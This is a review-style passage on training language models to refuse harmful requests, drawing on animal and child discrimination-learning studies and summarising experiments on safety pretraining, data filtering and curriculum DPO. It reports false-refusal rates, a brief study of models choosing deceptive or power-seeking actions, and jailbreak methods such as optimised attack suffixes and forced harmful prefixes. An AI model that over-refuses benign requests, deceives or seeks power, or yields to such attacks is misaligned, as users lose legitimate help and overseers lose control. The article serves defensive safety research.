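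Later work on intervention was mainly in robotics and other physical control. *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (2018) treated the Atari scheme as one example of learning from interventions, and described a related system in which a classifier detects unsafe states and hands control to a policy learned from human demonstrations. *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (2019) combined intervention with programs that learn a model of their surroundings. According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), later methods learned from the interventions themselves, for instance by treating the moment a person steps in as a negative reward, but generally still relied on a human operator to watch and decide when to act. In *UniIntervene++*, a second program that learns alongside the first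 watches and decides instead, and a person stays ready to take over if both go wrong.

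## Showing the model harmful material early in training

Terrace showed his early-progressive pigeons the green key before they had much practice at pecking the red one. Developers of language models usually work in the opposite order, pretraining a model first and teaching it to refuse afterwards. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes a developer that removed sexual content and personal data from the pretraining text but introduced principles of conduct only later, in separate safety training for a copy of the pretrained model.

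By then a model has had a lot of practice at continuing harmful material, because it has learned to predict web text that contains threats, scams and instructions for crimes. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect by rewriting harmful requests as the openings of passages and giving them to a model that had only been pretrained. The model produced a harmful continuation 44.1 per cent of the time. Ordinary pretraining therefore shows a model harmful requests early, but often with the answers attached, which is like sometimes rewarding a pigeon with grain for pecking the green key.

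Including harmful requests in pretraining, together with the right responses, would match Terrace's early condition more closely. Several groups have tried this since 2025, and some have varied when in training they start.

### Rewriting harmful web text

Maini and colleagues pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They used automatic classifiers to score web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful), then treated the pages differently according to score.

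A language model rewrote pages scoring 1 to 3, keeping the facts and explaining the harm. A page about a postcard of a lynching, for example, became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. Pages scoring 4 or 5 became dialogues in which a user asks for something harmful and an assistant declines and gives a reason. The researchers also turned these dialogues into essays on ethics.

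Finally, they inserted a warning tag at random points in harmful text so that the model would learn to associate the tag with such text. After training, a procedure called SafeBeam keeps several candidate continuations as the model writes, and at each step discards the half for which the model assigns the highest probability to the tag coming next.

The table gives the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer, at three points in training.

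| Stage | Standard pretraining | Safety pretraining | Safety pretraining with SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 44.1% | 28.8% | 11.6% |
| After fine-tuning that included refusals | 1.6% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| After further fine-tuning on school maths | 38.8% | 23.0% | 8.3% |

The standard model lost most of the benefit of late refusal training, shown in the middle row, when it was then trained on maths problems that contained nothing harmful. Safety pretraining reduced this loss but did not prevent it, and the attack success rate still rose from 0.7 to 23.0 per cent. SafeBeam brought the rate down much further, but it works partly by intercepting harmful text that the model might otherwise have written, like the Blocker in the Atari experiments.

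The researchers also added the components one at a time and measured attack success after the maths training. Attacks succeeded 38.8 per cent of the time against a model pretrained on unaltered web text. Training only on pages with a score of 0 raised the rate to 43.8 per cent. Adding the rewritten pages lowered it to 33.6 per cent, the refusal dialogues to 25.1, and the essays to 23.0.

With all the other measures in place, about 8 per cent of attacks succeeded after the maths training when the warning tags were part of pretraining, compared with about 30 per cent when the tags appeared only in fine-tuning. However, pretraining has room for far more tagged text than fine-tuning does, so the difference may be due to quantity as well as timing.

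### Starting after 0, 20 or 60 per cent of pretraining

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, varied when they introduced safety material. They kept the material and the model size the same, and pretrained each model on 600 billion tokens. One model's training data included the rewritten pages and refusal dialogues from the beginning. Two others trained only on safe text at first, and the researchers added the safety material after 20 per cent of pretraining for one and 60 per cent for the other. A fourth trained on safe text throughout. They ran the whole comparison with and without the warning tags.

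All the models then went through the same fine-tuning, which included refusals, followed by one pass through the maths problems. The researchers tested them with SafeBeam and with standard decoding, which draws each token from the model's ten most likely candidates.

| Test | Best start with standard decoding | Best start with SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful continuations after pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
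| Harmful answers after fine-tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| Harmful answers after maths training | About 20% | 0% |
| Resistance to optimised attack strings | Little difference | 20% or 60% |

The attack strings in the last row are characters added to a request. A search program adjusts these characters until the model is likely to begin its answer with "Sure".

Right after pretraining, the model that had read only safe text was the least safe of the four under standard decoding, so leaving out S− entirely was worse than introducing it at any of the times tested. This fits the pigeon theory reasonably well, since a bird trained only on red will peck green when it first appears.

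The advantage of waiting until 20 or 60 per cent of the way through training fits Terrace's result less well. If that result carried over directly, the model trained on the safety material from the start should have been the safest, but under standard decoding it was not. Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may need some grasp of language before it can learn more than shallow rules about safety, but they did not test this explanation.

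A start at 60 per cent may also not count as late. Terrace's late birds had spent 21 sessions pecking a key for food, whereas a model 60 per cent of the way through pretraining has been trained on a lot of text but has not been fine-tuned to answer users' requests. If the habit that matters is answering requests, all three starting points come before it is well established. The experiment would then compare three early starts, and the true late condition would be a model that is first trained on refusals during fine-tuning.

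Under standard decoding, early safety material did not make the models refuse more benign requests. Models that started at 0 or 20 per cent answered slightly more of the requests in Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. With SafeBeam they refused slightly more often, but a larger share of their answers were helpful. Most Alpaca requests look nothing like harmful ones, so this is a weak test of whether a model can handle boundary pairs.

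General ability did not obviously suffer either. Average scores on seven standard tests were 37.2 per cent for the model that started at 0 per cent, 36.7 for the one that started at 20 per cent, 35.6 for the one that started at 60 per cent and 36.1 for the safe-only model. On TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, the model that started at 0 per cent scored 12.7 per cent and the safe-only model scored 6.0. Rewriting harmful pages may have preserved facts that dropping the pages would have lost.

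The researchers also examined whether the models represented safe and harmful text differently. They recorded each model's internal activity at the end of 500 safe and 500 harmful passages, then fitted a linear probe, a simple classifier, to tell the two apart. On new passages, the probe separated the two best in the model trained on tagged safety material from the start. Starting early without tags helped only slightly.

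The model with the clearest internal separation between harmful and safe text was therefore not the safest under standard decoding. The separation did not fully control the model's output. SafeBeam uses the separation explicitly by looking up the probability of the tag, which may be why it benefited most from early exposure to harmful material.

The main weakness of the experiment is that an earlier start also meant more safety material. This material could appear during 600 billion tokens of pretraining for the first model, 480 billion for the second, 240 billion for the third and zero for the last. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that quantity cannot be the whole explanation, because safety did not rise steadily with the amount of material.

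That reply rules out only the simplest version of the objection. A moderate amount of harmful material could still work better than a small or large amount, regardless of when the model sees it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this kind of pattern in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, where they varied the amount of toxic text in pretraining but not its timing.

### Keeping the amount of safety text the same

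In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) dealt with this problem by giving two models the same safety text at different times. They trained models with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. They inserted a first-person comment, averaging 53 tokens, into about a tenth of the documents. Each comment judged the preceding text against a written list of values. Half the commented text was harmful and half was benign.

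One model trained on the comments throughout pretraining. The other trained on the same documents without comments, then on all the comments in the final stage of pretraining. Both then had identical fine-tuning.

The early model followed the list of values more closely than the late model and made better choices in moral dilemmas of a kind that training had not covered. On the dilemmas, it led by about 19 percentage points, compared with about 4 in a smaller version of the experiment. These tests measured which of several given options the model gave the highest probability, so they do not show how it would respond when writing freely.

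The results for refusals were different. Minder and colleagues tested the models with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around refusals. Both models resisted them better than models trained without comments, but the late model did as well as the early one or slightly better. The late model had spent most of pretraining learning to predict harmful text with no comment attached, which should have put it at a disadvantage if a practised habit were the main obstacle to learning refusals.

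The same team also used smaller models to test which features of the comments mattered. Placing comments only in harmful documents, or only in benign ones, weakened both resistance to jailbreaks and adherence to the values. This is the expected result if the model was learning a discrimination, which requires examples of both S+ and S−.

They also ran Maini and colleagues' released model through two demanding tests of false refusal. It refused 33.2 per cent of benign prompts, compared with 13.6 to 17.2 per cent for the smaller models in their own experiments. When they fine-tuned the same pretrained model on their own data instead, false refusals fell to 17.3 per cent, but attacks succeeded more often. The fine-tuning data therefore seems to have had a large effect on false refusals, regardless of the pretraining data.

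*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) also found that late material can be surprisingly effective. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters with and without invented documents about AI systems behaving well in high-stakes situations, then tested whether the models would choose a good or a bad action in similar situations. Before fine-tuning, a model trained without these documents chose the bad action 45 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for a model that had them throughout training.

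After fine-tuning, the model that saw the documents throughout training chose badly 13.2 per cent of the time. A model that saw them only in the last 1 per cent of training before fine-tuning chose badly 15.2 per cent of the time, with about a tenth as many documents. The test concerned deception and power-seeking, which are quite different from refusing a user's request, but the result is some evidence against the view that good behaviour must be learned from the first token.

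*Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) looked at refusals more directly. Adding safety text in the last part of pretraining made later DPO training erode refusals less. A single pass through 219 million tokens of this text gave most of the benefit of repeating it to fill 500 million.

These experiments give fairly modest support for early introduction. Including safety material in pretraining appears to make refusals more durable than fine-tuning alone does, but there is much less evidence that the material must be present from the start, at least for refusals. Restarting pretraining is also extremely expensive, while a developer can add a late stage to an existing model.

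### "Train when young"

Some animal trainers would expect the earliest start to work best. Puppies and newly weaned rats are often easier to teach than adults, and early lessons can be harder to undo. For language models, "train when young" would mean starting reinforcement learning from human feedback as soon as a model does anything recognisably good or bad, then repeating it at intervals throughout training. The hope is that values learned early would shape everything the model learns afterwards.

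The biological reason for this advice does not obviously apply to language models. Young mammals may learn easily because their brains are unusually changeable while they depend on their parents. The nearest equivalent in a language model is the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the model. Developers choose the learning rate and can raise it again later, as Tice and colleagues did in the final stage of pretraining.

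The timing experiment by Sam and colleagues only partly supports the advice. Starting at 0 per cent gave the clearest internal separation and the best results on most tests with SafeBeam. But under standard decoding, the most common way to run the model, a model that had first read safe text for a while was usually safer, so a trainer who followed the advice strictly would have started at the wrong point for that method.

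However, Sam and colleagues trained their models on written examples and did not try early reinforcement learning. A model near the beginning of pretraining writes mostly gibberish, so in reinforcement learning nearly all its answers would get the same low score and, as with the groups of 16 refusals, it would learn nothing from them. Written examples avoid this problem, so they are the more plausible way to start early in training.

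The advice to repeat the lessons has better support. Minder and colleagues trained their finished models further on 60,000 chemistry examples. Attack success on one set of direct harmful requests rose from about 2 per cent to between 20 and 60 per cent, and the models whose training had included the comments from the start had no clear advantage. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples brought the rate back to about 2 per cent for every model.

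### Whether to leave harmful text out

If harmful text in the pretraining data, the second kind of error, teaches a model to continue harmful requests, filtering it out would keep the model from learning from it. The safe-only models of Maini and Sam suggest that filtering can backfire, but it has also produced some of the most durable safeguards on record.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered their training data to remove text about biology that could be relevant to weapons. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, and their stricter filter removed about 8 per cent of the documents. The filtered models performed much worse than unfiltered ones on the removed topics and about as well on unrelated topics.

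The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The filtering withstood up to 10,000 steps of this training, whereas a few hundred steps or fewer can undo most other safeguards. A filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, which was the main gap in the defence.

Li, Chen and colleagues reached almost the opposite conclusion about toxic language. They pretrained models with about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of posts from the anonymous forum 4chan, which made up between 0 and 25 per cent of each model's training data. They expected a model trained on more toxic language to represent it more distinctly, making it easier to suppress.

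They first tested the reasoning on a tiny model trained on artificial sequences. A model stores different features of its input as directions in a space of numbers, and if there are more features than dimensions, some directions must overlap. The researchers defined the entanglement of feature i as its largest overlap with any other feature:

entanglement(i) = max over j ≠ i of |v_i · v_j|

Here v_i is the direction for feature i, scaled to length 1. An entanglement of 0 means a trainer could change this feature without disturbing the others, and 1 means it shares a direction with another feature. Features that were rare in the training data had high entanglement, and more examples lowered it.

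The larger models behaved similarly. Linear probes detected toxic text slightly but reliably better in the model trained on the most 4chan posts. The next table compares toxicity scores, from 0 to 100, for text generated by a model trained on data with no 4chan posts and one trained on data with 10 per cent. Steering means shifting the model's internal activity away from the toxic direction as it generates text.

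| Treatment after pretraining | No 4chan posts | 10% 4chan posts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Although the toxic text made the untreated model worse, it improved the treated models. The improvement was very small for supervised fine-tuning, the method closest to errorless training. Strong steering also made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. The benefit with steering peaked at 10 per cent toxic text, but Li and colleagues describe that figure as specific to their small models, so a developer would have to find the right amount by experiment.

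The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers had different goals. O'Brien and colleagues wanted to keep the model from knowing certain facts, while Li and colleagues wanted it to recognise a kind of language and avoid producing it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this explanation in their paper. Precise scientific knowledge comes from a small number of documents, so removing those documents removes the knowledge. A tendency to be toxic or to comply with harmful requests doesn't depend on special facts and can arise from almost any text.

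*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that models could still recognise a subject, and learn to refuse questions about it, when most of the text about it had been filtered out of their training data. This suggests that a model may not need to read much about a subject to refuse it. According to the paper, the model only has to tell familiar text from unfamiliar text. Toxic language is harder to recognise this way, because it often consists of ordinary words in a different context. Many harmful requests are also made up of ordinary words. For example, a question about getting into a neighbour's wifi contains no word that a filter would have removed.

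A model can also work out filtered information from the texts that remain. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) showed this in an invented world of drugs and their effects. They kept texts saying that a certain drug causes heart failure, since a patient might need to know, but removed every text that started from heart failure and named a drug to cause it. The model learned the link from the permitted texts and could sometimes reverse it. When the researchers wrote the beginning of its answer, it gave the forbidden information in 30.6 per cent of cases. Removing all mention of harmful effects nearly eliminated these answers, but accuracy on safe questions fell from 73.5 to 53.9 per cent.

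Their alternative was to keep the permitted facts and insert a verdict of "Safe" or "Unsafe" after every short stretch of pretraining text. This cut the 30.6 per cent to 7.6 per cent and left accuracy at 75.0 per cent. They also tried it on real web text with a model of 1.7 billion parameters. A model trained on the verdicts in both pretraining and fine-tuning caught 91.2 per cent of the unsafe answers in a test set, against 80.4 per cent for one trained on them only in fine-tuning. It also raised slightly more false alarms. Because it had seen many more verdicts, this comparison again mixes the effect of timing with that of quantity.

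For errorless refusal training, the evidence favours keeping harmful requests in the training data with refusals attached, because a model cannot learn to treat those requests differently if they never appear. Filtering is still useful for removing dangerous facts, especially if the developer plans to publish the model's weights. Li, Tang and colleagues found that, after fine-tuning on harmful examples, attacks succeeded 7.0 per cent of the time when the developer controlled how customers fine-tuned and ran the model, and 79.5 per cent of the time without that control.

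## Moving from obvious cases to close ones

Terrace's second condition was to change the green key gradually, so that each version was only slightly harder to leave alone than the one before. The equivalent in refusal training is to start with requests that are plainly harmful or plainly benign and move towards pairs that are hard to tell apart. Researchers have tested gradual change on children, on networks simple enough to describe with equations, and on language models, and it worked best on the children.

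### Circles and ellipses

Sidman and Stoddard (1967), in *The effectiveness of fading in programming a simultaneous form discrimination*, taught children with intellectual disabilities to tell circles from ellipses. Nine children were given only the final task and were rewarded only for correct choices. Another ten were rewarded the same way but started with a difference they could already see, between a bright key with a circle on it and dark, blank keys. The dark keys gradually brightened until only the circle distinguished the correct key. Then ellipses gradually appeared on the blank keys.

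Seven of the ten children on the programme learned to tell circles from ellipses, compared with one of the nine without it. If the programme had made no difference, a result at least this favourable to it would occur about 1.5 per cent of the time. The three who failed on the programme never reached the ellipses. Every child who learned to pick a shape over a blank key also learned the final task.

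Sidman and Stoddard then tried to teach the intermediate step, telling a shape from blank keys, by reward alone to the eight children who had failed without the programme. Six learned it, but only three of those six then learned to tell circles from ellipses, and all three made more errors than any of the seven children who had succeeded on the programme. Knowing the intermediate step was therefore not enough for half the children who moved abruptly from it to the final task. However, these children had already failed the final task once, which may partly explain their difficulty.

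A companion study the two researchers published the same year suggests that it could have. They first taught children to tell a circle from quite flat ellipses. Some of the children then saw gradually rounder ellipses, and made few errors until they could barely see the difference. The others started with ellipses they could not tell from a circle, and each error moved them to a flatter, easier one. These children fell into systematic patterns of wrong choices, which continued even after the shapes became easy enough to distinguish. Most eventually began choosing correctly, and then progressed to ellipses much rounder than the one at which they had recovered. This means that some of their earlier errors were on ellipses they were able to tell from a circle.

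In 1968, Paul Touchette reported a similar problem in boys with severe intellectual disabilities. Most failed to learn a simple discrimination by trial and error, while gradually changing the stimuli usually taught it with few errors. Trial-and-error training tended to interfere with later learning by the gradual method.

These were small studies of children who found the tasks very hard, but they give a reason for gradual change that the pigeon work does not. A learner facing a problem it cannot yet solve may pick up a bad rule and then apply it to problems it could have solved. A language model that cannot yet separate two kinds of request might similarly learn to refuse both. The companion study's remedy, going back to easier items after an error, would be simple to copy in training, but its effect on refusals is untested.

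### Why order can matter for a network

Frustration might explain some of the children's failures, but order can also matter for a simple network, which doesn't get frustrated. Saglietti, Sarao Mannelli and Saxe (2021) found this in *An Analytical Theory of Curriculum Learning in Teacher-Student Networks*. In their model, one network (the teacher) sorts examples into two classes, and a second (the student) learns to reproduce its labels. Each example is a list of numbers, some of which don't affect the teacher's label. These irrelevant numbers are all close to zero in easy examples and vary widely in hard ones. The student has to learn which numbers are irrelevant and how to weigh the rest.

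The student's accuracy is

accuracy = 1/2 + (1/π) arcsin( R / √(T(Q_r + ΔQ_i)) )

Here Q_r and Q_i measure the size of the student's weights on relevant and irrelevant numbers, T measures the size of the teacher's weights, R is the overlap between student and teacher, and Δ is the variance of the irrelevant numbers. Suppose the student has the relevant weights exactly right but equally large weights on the irrelevant numbers, so that R, T, Q_r and Q_i all equal 1. Its accuracy is then 100 per cent on easy examples, where Δ is 0, and 75 per cent on hard examples, where Δ is 1.

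Easy examples let the student find the relevant weights without interference. When each example was used only once, a student that saw easy examples first learned faster than one that saw the same examples shuffled, but ended up only slightly more accurate. The benefit also depended on having many irrelevant features. Saglietti and colleagues cite experiments by Pashler and Mozer in which people sorted cartoon creatures by a single feature, such as the length of their horns. Exaggerating that feature at first helped a lot when three quarters of the features were irrelevant, but did not help when none were.

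This is mildly encouraging for refusal training, because most of a request's features, such as its length, politeness and topic, have little to do with whether it is harmful. But the same theory gives a reason to expect no benefit. Developers often go through their training data several times. If the student trains on the easy examples until it stops improving and then does the same with the hard ones, its final weights depend only on the hard examples, because in this model each set of examples has a single best solution.

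The researchers restored the benefit by adding a penalty for moving away from what the student had learned earlier:

(γ/2) ‖W₂ − W₁‖²

W₁ holds the weights at the end of the easy stage, W₂ holds the current weights, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. With a well-chosen γ, the student trained in stages was more accurate than one trained on all the examples at once. Ordering examples by difficulty may therefore require a matching change in the training method.

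Large networks can have many good solutions as well as bad ones that are hard to leave, so an early stage could have a lasting effect without a penalty. Sarao Mannelli, Ivashynka and colleagues (2024), in *Tilting the Odds at the Lottery*, studied the simplest case of this kind, a network with one hidden layer and examples in four clusters. Two opposite clusters form one class, and the remaining two form the second. The network needs at least four hidden units, one for each cluster. If two units start out pointing at the same cluster, another cluster may never get a unit.

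They modelled fading by multiplying each cluster's distance from the centre by a factor that started at 3 and fell steadily to 1 over the first tenth of training. The random noise in the examples stayed the same throughout. For comparison, they trained a second network on the same mixture of exaggerated and ordinary examples in random order, and a third on ordinary examples only.

Fading helped most at intermediate noise levels, where it sped up training and left fewer clusters uncovered. With very noisy examples, none of the networks did much better than chance. With very little noise, fading could make the final result slightly worse, because the strong early signal led the network to settle on the nearest solution, which was sometimes a bad one. A little noise at the start would have helped the network move away from that solution.

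Adding hidden units shrank the advantage of fading. A network with many spare units is likely to start with at least one near each cluster, so fading helps less. The researchers found the same pattern in image classifiers and suggest it may explain why ordering examples so seldom helps in deep learning. They leave open whether the pattern applies to language models, which have a huge number of parameters but are also used for much harder tasks.

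### Mixed results in language models

*Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026) reports that simple easy-to-hard ordering did not consistently improve language models' performance on new problems. The researchers tested medium-sized models, using fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on artificial logic problems whose difficulty they could control exactly. The schedules were fixed in advance, so an order that adapts to the model's progress could still do better.

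In pretraining, the effect of ordering the data seems to depend on the skill. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (Elgaar and Amiri, 2026) found that ordering text by the variety of its verbs raised accuracy on one kind of question grammar by about 9 percentage points on average in models with 14 to 410 million parameters. The smallest model gained the most, and the largest gained nothing. Ordering text by word frequency lowered accuracy on another grammatical skill by about 14 points. That order put a lot of code and templated text early in training, which may have left the models with less early exposure to the relevant sentences. A developer who sorts harmful requests by a convenient measure of difficulty could have the same problem, since the easiest requests might mostly be about one subject.

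*Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) gives better evidence that order itself can help. The researchers trained a model on text ordered from easy to hard, then shuffled the text it had seen up to its best point and trained a new model on that. The new model did better than one trained on a random sample of all the text, so part of the benefit came from leaving out the hardest text. But it did worse than the model that had seen the same text in order.

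Ordering may also make training steadier without improving the best result. In *Similarity-Guided Curriculum Fine-Tuning of LLMs for Neural Architecture Synthesis* (2026), models learned to write designs for neural networks. Random order matched the best result from ordered training at most steps, but at one point a model trained in random order produced no working design in 15 attempts. No ordered run failed this badly. For a developer who wants few harmful answers during training, this steadiness could matter more than a better final score.

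### Training on easy preference pairs first

In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) ran the closest test of fading for refusals. They used DPO on pairs of one safe and one harmful answer, introduced in order of difficulty.

Filtering reduced 92,840 pairs from two public collections to 10,931. Most of the discarded pairs had the wrong labels for this purpose. In one collection, 82.2 per cent of the preferred answers were unsafe, because labellers had only marked the safer of two answers. In the other, 87.2 per cent of the rejected answers were safe, because the labels reflected helpfulness.

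To score a pair's difficulty, the researchers gave its prompt to the untrained model and let it answer. They used a small language model to turn this answer and the two stored answers into lists of numbers, called embeddings, which are similar for texts with similar meanings. The score is

m = cos(model's answer, safe answer) − cos(model's answer, harmful answer)

where cos is the cosine similarity of two embeddings, close to 1 for texts that are very alike. If the model's answer has a similarity of 0.8 to the safe answer and 0.3 to the harmful one, m is 0.5 and the pair counts as easy. If the figures are the other way round, m is −0.5 and the pair is hard. The easiest pairs are thus the ones on which the model already behaves most nearly as it should, which fits de Melo and colleagues' rule of starting with stimuli that already produce different behaviour.

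The training method, Staged-Competence, sorts the pairs from easy to hard and splits them into three equal groups. The model trains on each group in turn. Within a group, it starts with the easiest pairs and draws from a pool that grows over time. The share of the group in the pool after a fraction t of the stage is

c(t) = √((1 − c₀²)t + c₀²)

with c₀ = 0.01. A quarter of the way through the stage, half of the pairs are available. The rest join more and more slowly, giving the model time to absorb each addition.

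The method also changes the reference model between stages. DPO compares the model in training with a reference, normally a frozen copy of the model as it was before training. If G is how much further the model now favours the safe answer over the harmful one than the reference does, measured in log-probability, the loss for a pair in this experiment is

−ln σ(0.1 × G), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

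The strength of each update is proportional to σ(−0.1 × G). This factor starts at 0.5, when the model and the reference are identical, and falls to about 0.05 once G reaches 30. At the end of each stage, Staged-Competence makes the current model the new reference, which resets G to zero and returns the updates to full strength for the next group of pairs.

Kumar and colleagues trained three models, LLaMA-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Yi-1.5-9B, each with three random seeds. They tested the models on three collections of harmful requests that differed noticeably from the training prompts. Before training, the models gave harmful answers about 85 per cent of the time. The next table shows the average rate across models and collections after training with Staged-Competence and with four other methods.

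| Method | Order of the pairs | Reference model | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | Shuffled | Fixed | 23.5% |
| Sequential | Easy to hard | Fixed | 19.3% |
| Curri-DPO | Three stages, shuffled within each | Updated | 19.1% |
| Sqrt-Competence | One growing pool | Fixed | 13.9% |
| Staged-Competence | Three stages, each with a growing pool | Updated | 9.9% |

Staged-Competence also did best against attacks. Averaged over five kinds of jailbreak, the attack success rate fell from 37.4 per cent with standard DPO to 20.9 per cent. One attack forces the model to begin its reply with the first 20 tokens of a harmful answer. On Qwen, it succeeded 60.0 per cent of the time after standard DPO and 23.5 per cent after Staged-Competence. Staged-Competence probably helped because it lowered the probability of harmful text throughout an answer, not only in its opening words.

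The improvement was largest on subjects that were rare in the training data. Harmful answers fell from 29.7 to 7.5 per cent on categories that each made up less than 5 per cent of the training prompts, and from 16.5 to 4.4 per cent on the common categories. The models seem to have learned something fairly general about harmful requests. The training also lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 1 to 3 points.

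A language model judged all the answers. On a sample of 200, it agreed with human raters 93 per cent of the time, and 13 of its 14 mistakes were harmful answers that it labelled safe. The true rates of harmful answers are therefore probably somewhat higher for every method.

### How much of the gain comes from order

Standard DPO and Sequential differ only in order, so comparing them is the cleanest test of its effect. Order alone lowered harmful answers by about 4 points. This is a modest effect, especially since Qwen's results under standard DPO varied by 5 to 10 points between seeds.

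The growing pool had a larger effect, but it changes more than the order. Pairs that join the pool early are available for longer, so the model trains on them more often. If each batch is an even draw from the pool, then ignoring the tiny c₀, a pair at difficulty rank d (0 for the easiest, 1 for the hardest) gets

∫ from d² to 1 of dt/√t = 2(1 − d)

times the average amount of training. The easiest pairs get about twice the average, and the hardest tenth only about a tenth of it. In Sqrt-Competence, which has a single pool for all the data, the model hardly trains on the hardest pairs at all. Staged-Competence reduces the imbalance, because the hardest third of the data has a stage to itself.

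Some of the improvement may therefore come from avoiding hard pairs. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) found that overly difficult preference pairs made models worse, and that larger models could make use of a higher proportion of them. But *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) recommends keeping only the pairs that an already trained model finds hardest to tell apart. The two papers define difficulty differently, so they may not conflict. Kumar and colleagues could have separated the effect of order from that of emphasis by shuffling the same uneven mixture of pairs, or by presenting it from hard to easy, but neither is among the five methods they compared.

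The effect of model size is also puzzling. The theory of Sarao Mannelli and colleagues implies that fading should help less as networks grow, but in Kumar's experiments on three sizes of Qwen, fading's advantage over standard DPO grew from 1.6 points at 1.7 billion parameters to 13 at 4 billion and 29 at 8 billion. These were single runs on models from one family, all small by current standards. The results still suggest that the theory leaves out something important about preference training, perhaps the updates to the reference model.

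### Gradual but not errorless

Staged-Competence is a form of fading because it starts with examples the model handles well and moves in steps to those the model handles badly. But it isn't errorless training in any of the three senses that apply to a model.

First, the difficulty score requires a model with no working refusals to answer each prompt, and many of those answers were probably harmful, given the rate of harmful answers of about 85 per cent on the test requests. Second, every training pair contains a harmful answer as the rejected one. Third, the model starts out assigning a high probability to harmful text. Kumar and colleagues deliberately used "abliterated" models, versions with their refusals removed, so that any safe behaviour would have to come from the new training.

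Starting with such a model resembles Terrace's late-progressive condition, because the introduction is gradual but the habit of complying is already strong. The late-progressive birds made more errors than the early-progressive ones, so combining this schedule with an early start might reduce errors, though this is untested in language models. When the researchers applied their method to the original models, with refusals intact, there was little left to improve. The largest change was on one collection, where LLaMA's rate of harmful answers fell from 6.7 to 3.8 per cent.

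A developer could remove the first two kinds of error fairly easily. Instead of letting the model answer, the developer could score each prompt by the probability the model gives to a stored refusal, then fine-tune the model on refusals alone, from the most probable to the least. No one would have to write a harmful answer. However, the theory of Saglietti and colleagues and the logic experiments both give reasons to doubt that training in this order would still help.

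The experiment was also a weak test of false refusals, which Kumar and colleagues measured with XSTest, a set of benign prompts that resemble unsafe ones. Standard DPO gave false-refusal rates of 0.1, 0.0 and 1.6 per cent on the three models, and Staged-Competence gave 0.3, 0.0 and 1.1. It's reassuring that the extra safety did not come from refusing everything. But standard DPO's rates were already so low that the test could not show whether gradual training helps a model answer the benign half of a boundary pair.

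The training pairs also didn't directly teach the model to answer benign requests. Every rejected answer was harmful, so no pair had a needless refusal as its rejected answer. The difficulty score measured how far the model was from giving the safe answer, not how closely a harmful request resembled a benign one. Terrace and Sidman both moved S+ and S− towards each other. The equivalent for refusals would be to start with pairs such as a request for a bomb recipe and one for a bread recipe, and to finish with pairs that differ by a few words. Training would reward the right response to both requests at every step.

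### Learning fastest with some errors

A training schedule gentle enough to prevent mistakes would waste time if learning is fastest at a moderate error rate. In *The Eighty Five Percent Rule for optimal learning*, Wilson, Shenhav and colleagues (2019) derived a best error rate of about 15.9 per cent for a broad class of learners.

Suppose a learner sorts examples into two classes by estimating a single quantity whose true value is Δ. A large Δ means an easy example. The estimate contains random noise with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution and a standard deviation of 1/β, so β measures the learner's precision. The learner makes an error when noise pushes the estimate below zero, which happens with probability

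error rate = Φ(−βΔ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Learning raises β. To find the most useful difficulty, take the rate at which errors fall as β rises:

−∂(error rate)/∂β = Δ φ(βΔ)

where φ is the normal density. This quantity is small for very hard examples, because Δ is small, and also for very easy ones, because φ(βΔ) is. Differentiating with respect to Δ and using φ′(x) = −xφ(x) gives

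φ(βΔ)(1 − β²Δ²)

which is zero when βΔ = 1. The best error rate is therefore Φ(−1), or about 0.159. Since βΔ should stay at 1, the examples have to get harder as the learner gets more precise, while the error rate stays the same. This supports gradual change but not errorlessness.

Wilson and colleagues confirmed the figure in simulations of a single-layer network, a two-layer network that classified handwritten digits, and a model of how monkeys learn to judge motion. The figure depends on the learner choosing between two classes, learning from one example at a time, and following the gradient of its error rate. It also depends on the noise being Gaussian and on learning shrinking that noise without changing its shape. With two other noise distributions, the best error rates are 18.4 and 25 per cent. An ideal Bayesian learner with perfect memory would reach the same final beliefs whatever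 the order of its examples.

The rule also minimises training time, not the number of errors. In the same theory, if the trainer adjusts difficulty to hold the error rate constant, the number of trials needed to reach a given precision is proportional to 1/(xφ(x)), where x = βΔ. The next table applies this to a task that would take 1,000 trials at the best error rate.

| Error rate during training | Trials needed | Total errors |
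|---|---|---|
| 15.9% | 1,000 | 159 |
| 5% | 1,430 | 71 |
| 1% | 3,900 | 39 |
| 0.1% | 23,300 | 23 |

Training at a 5 per cent error rate takes less than 50 per cent longer than training at the rate the rule recommends, and it more than halves the errors. Below 1 per cent, training time rises steeply and few further errors are prevented. A developer who considered each error serious would choose a lower error rate than the rule recommends, though probably not the lowest possible.

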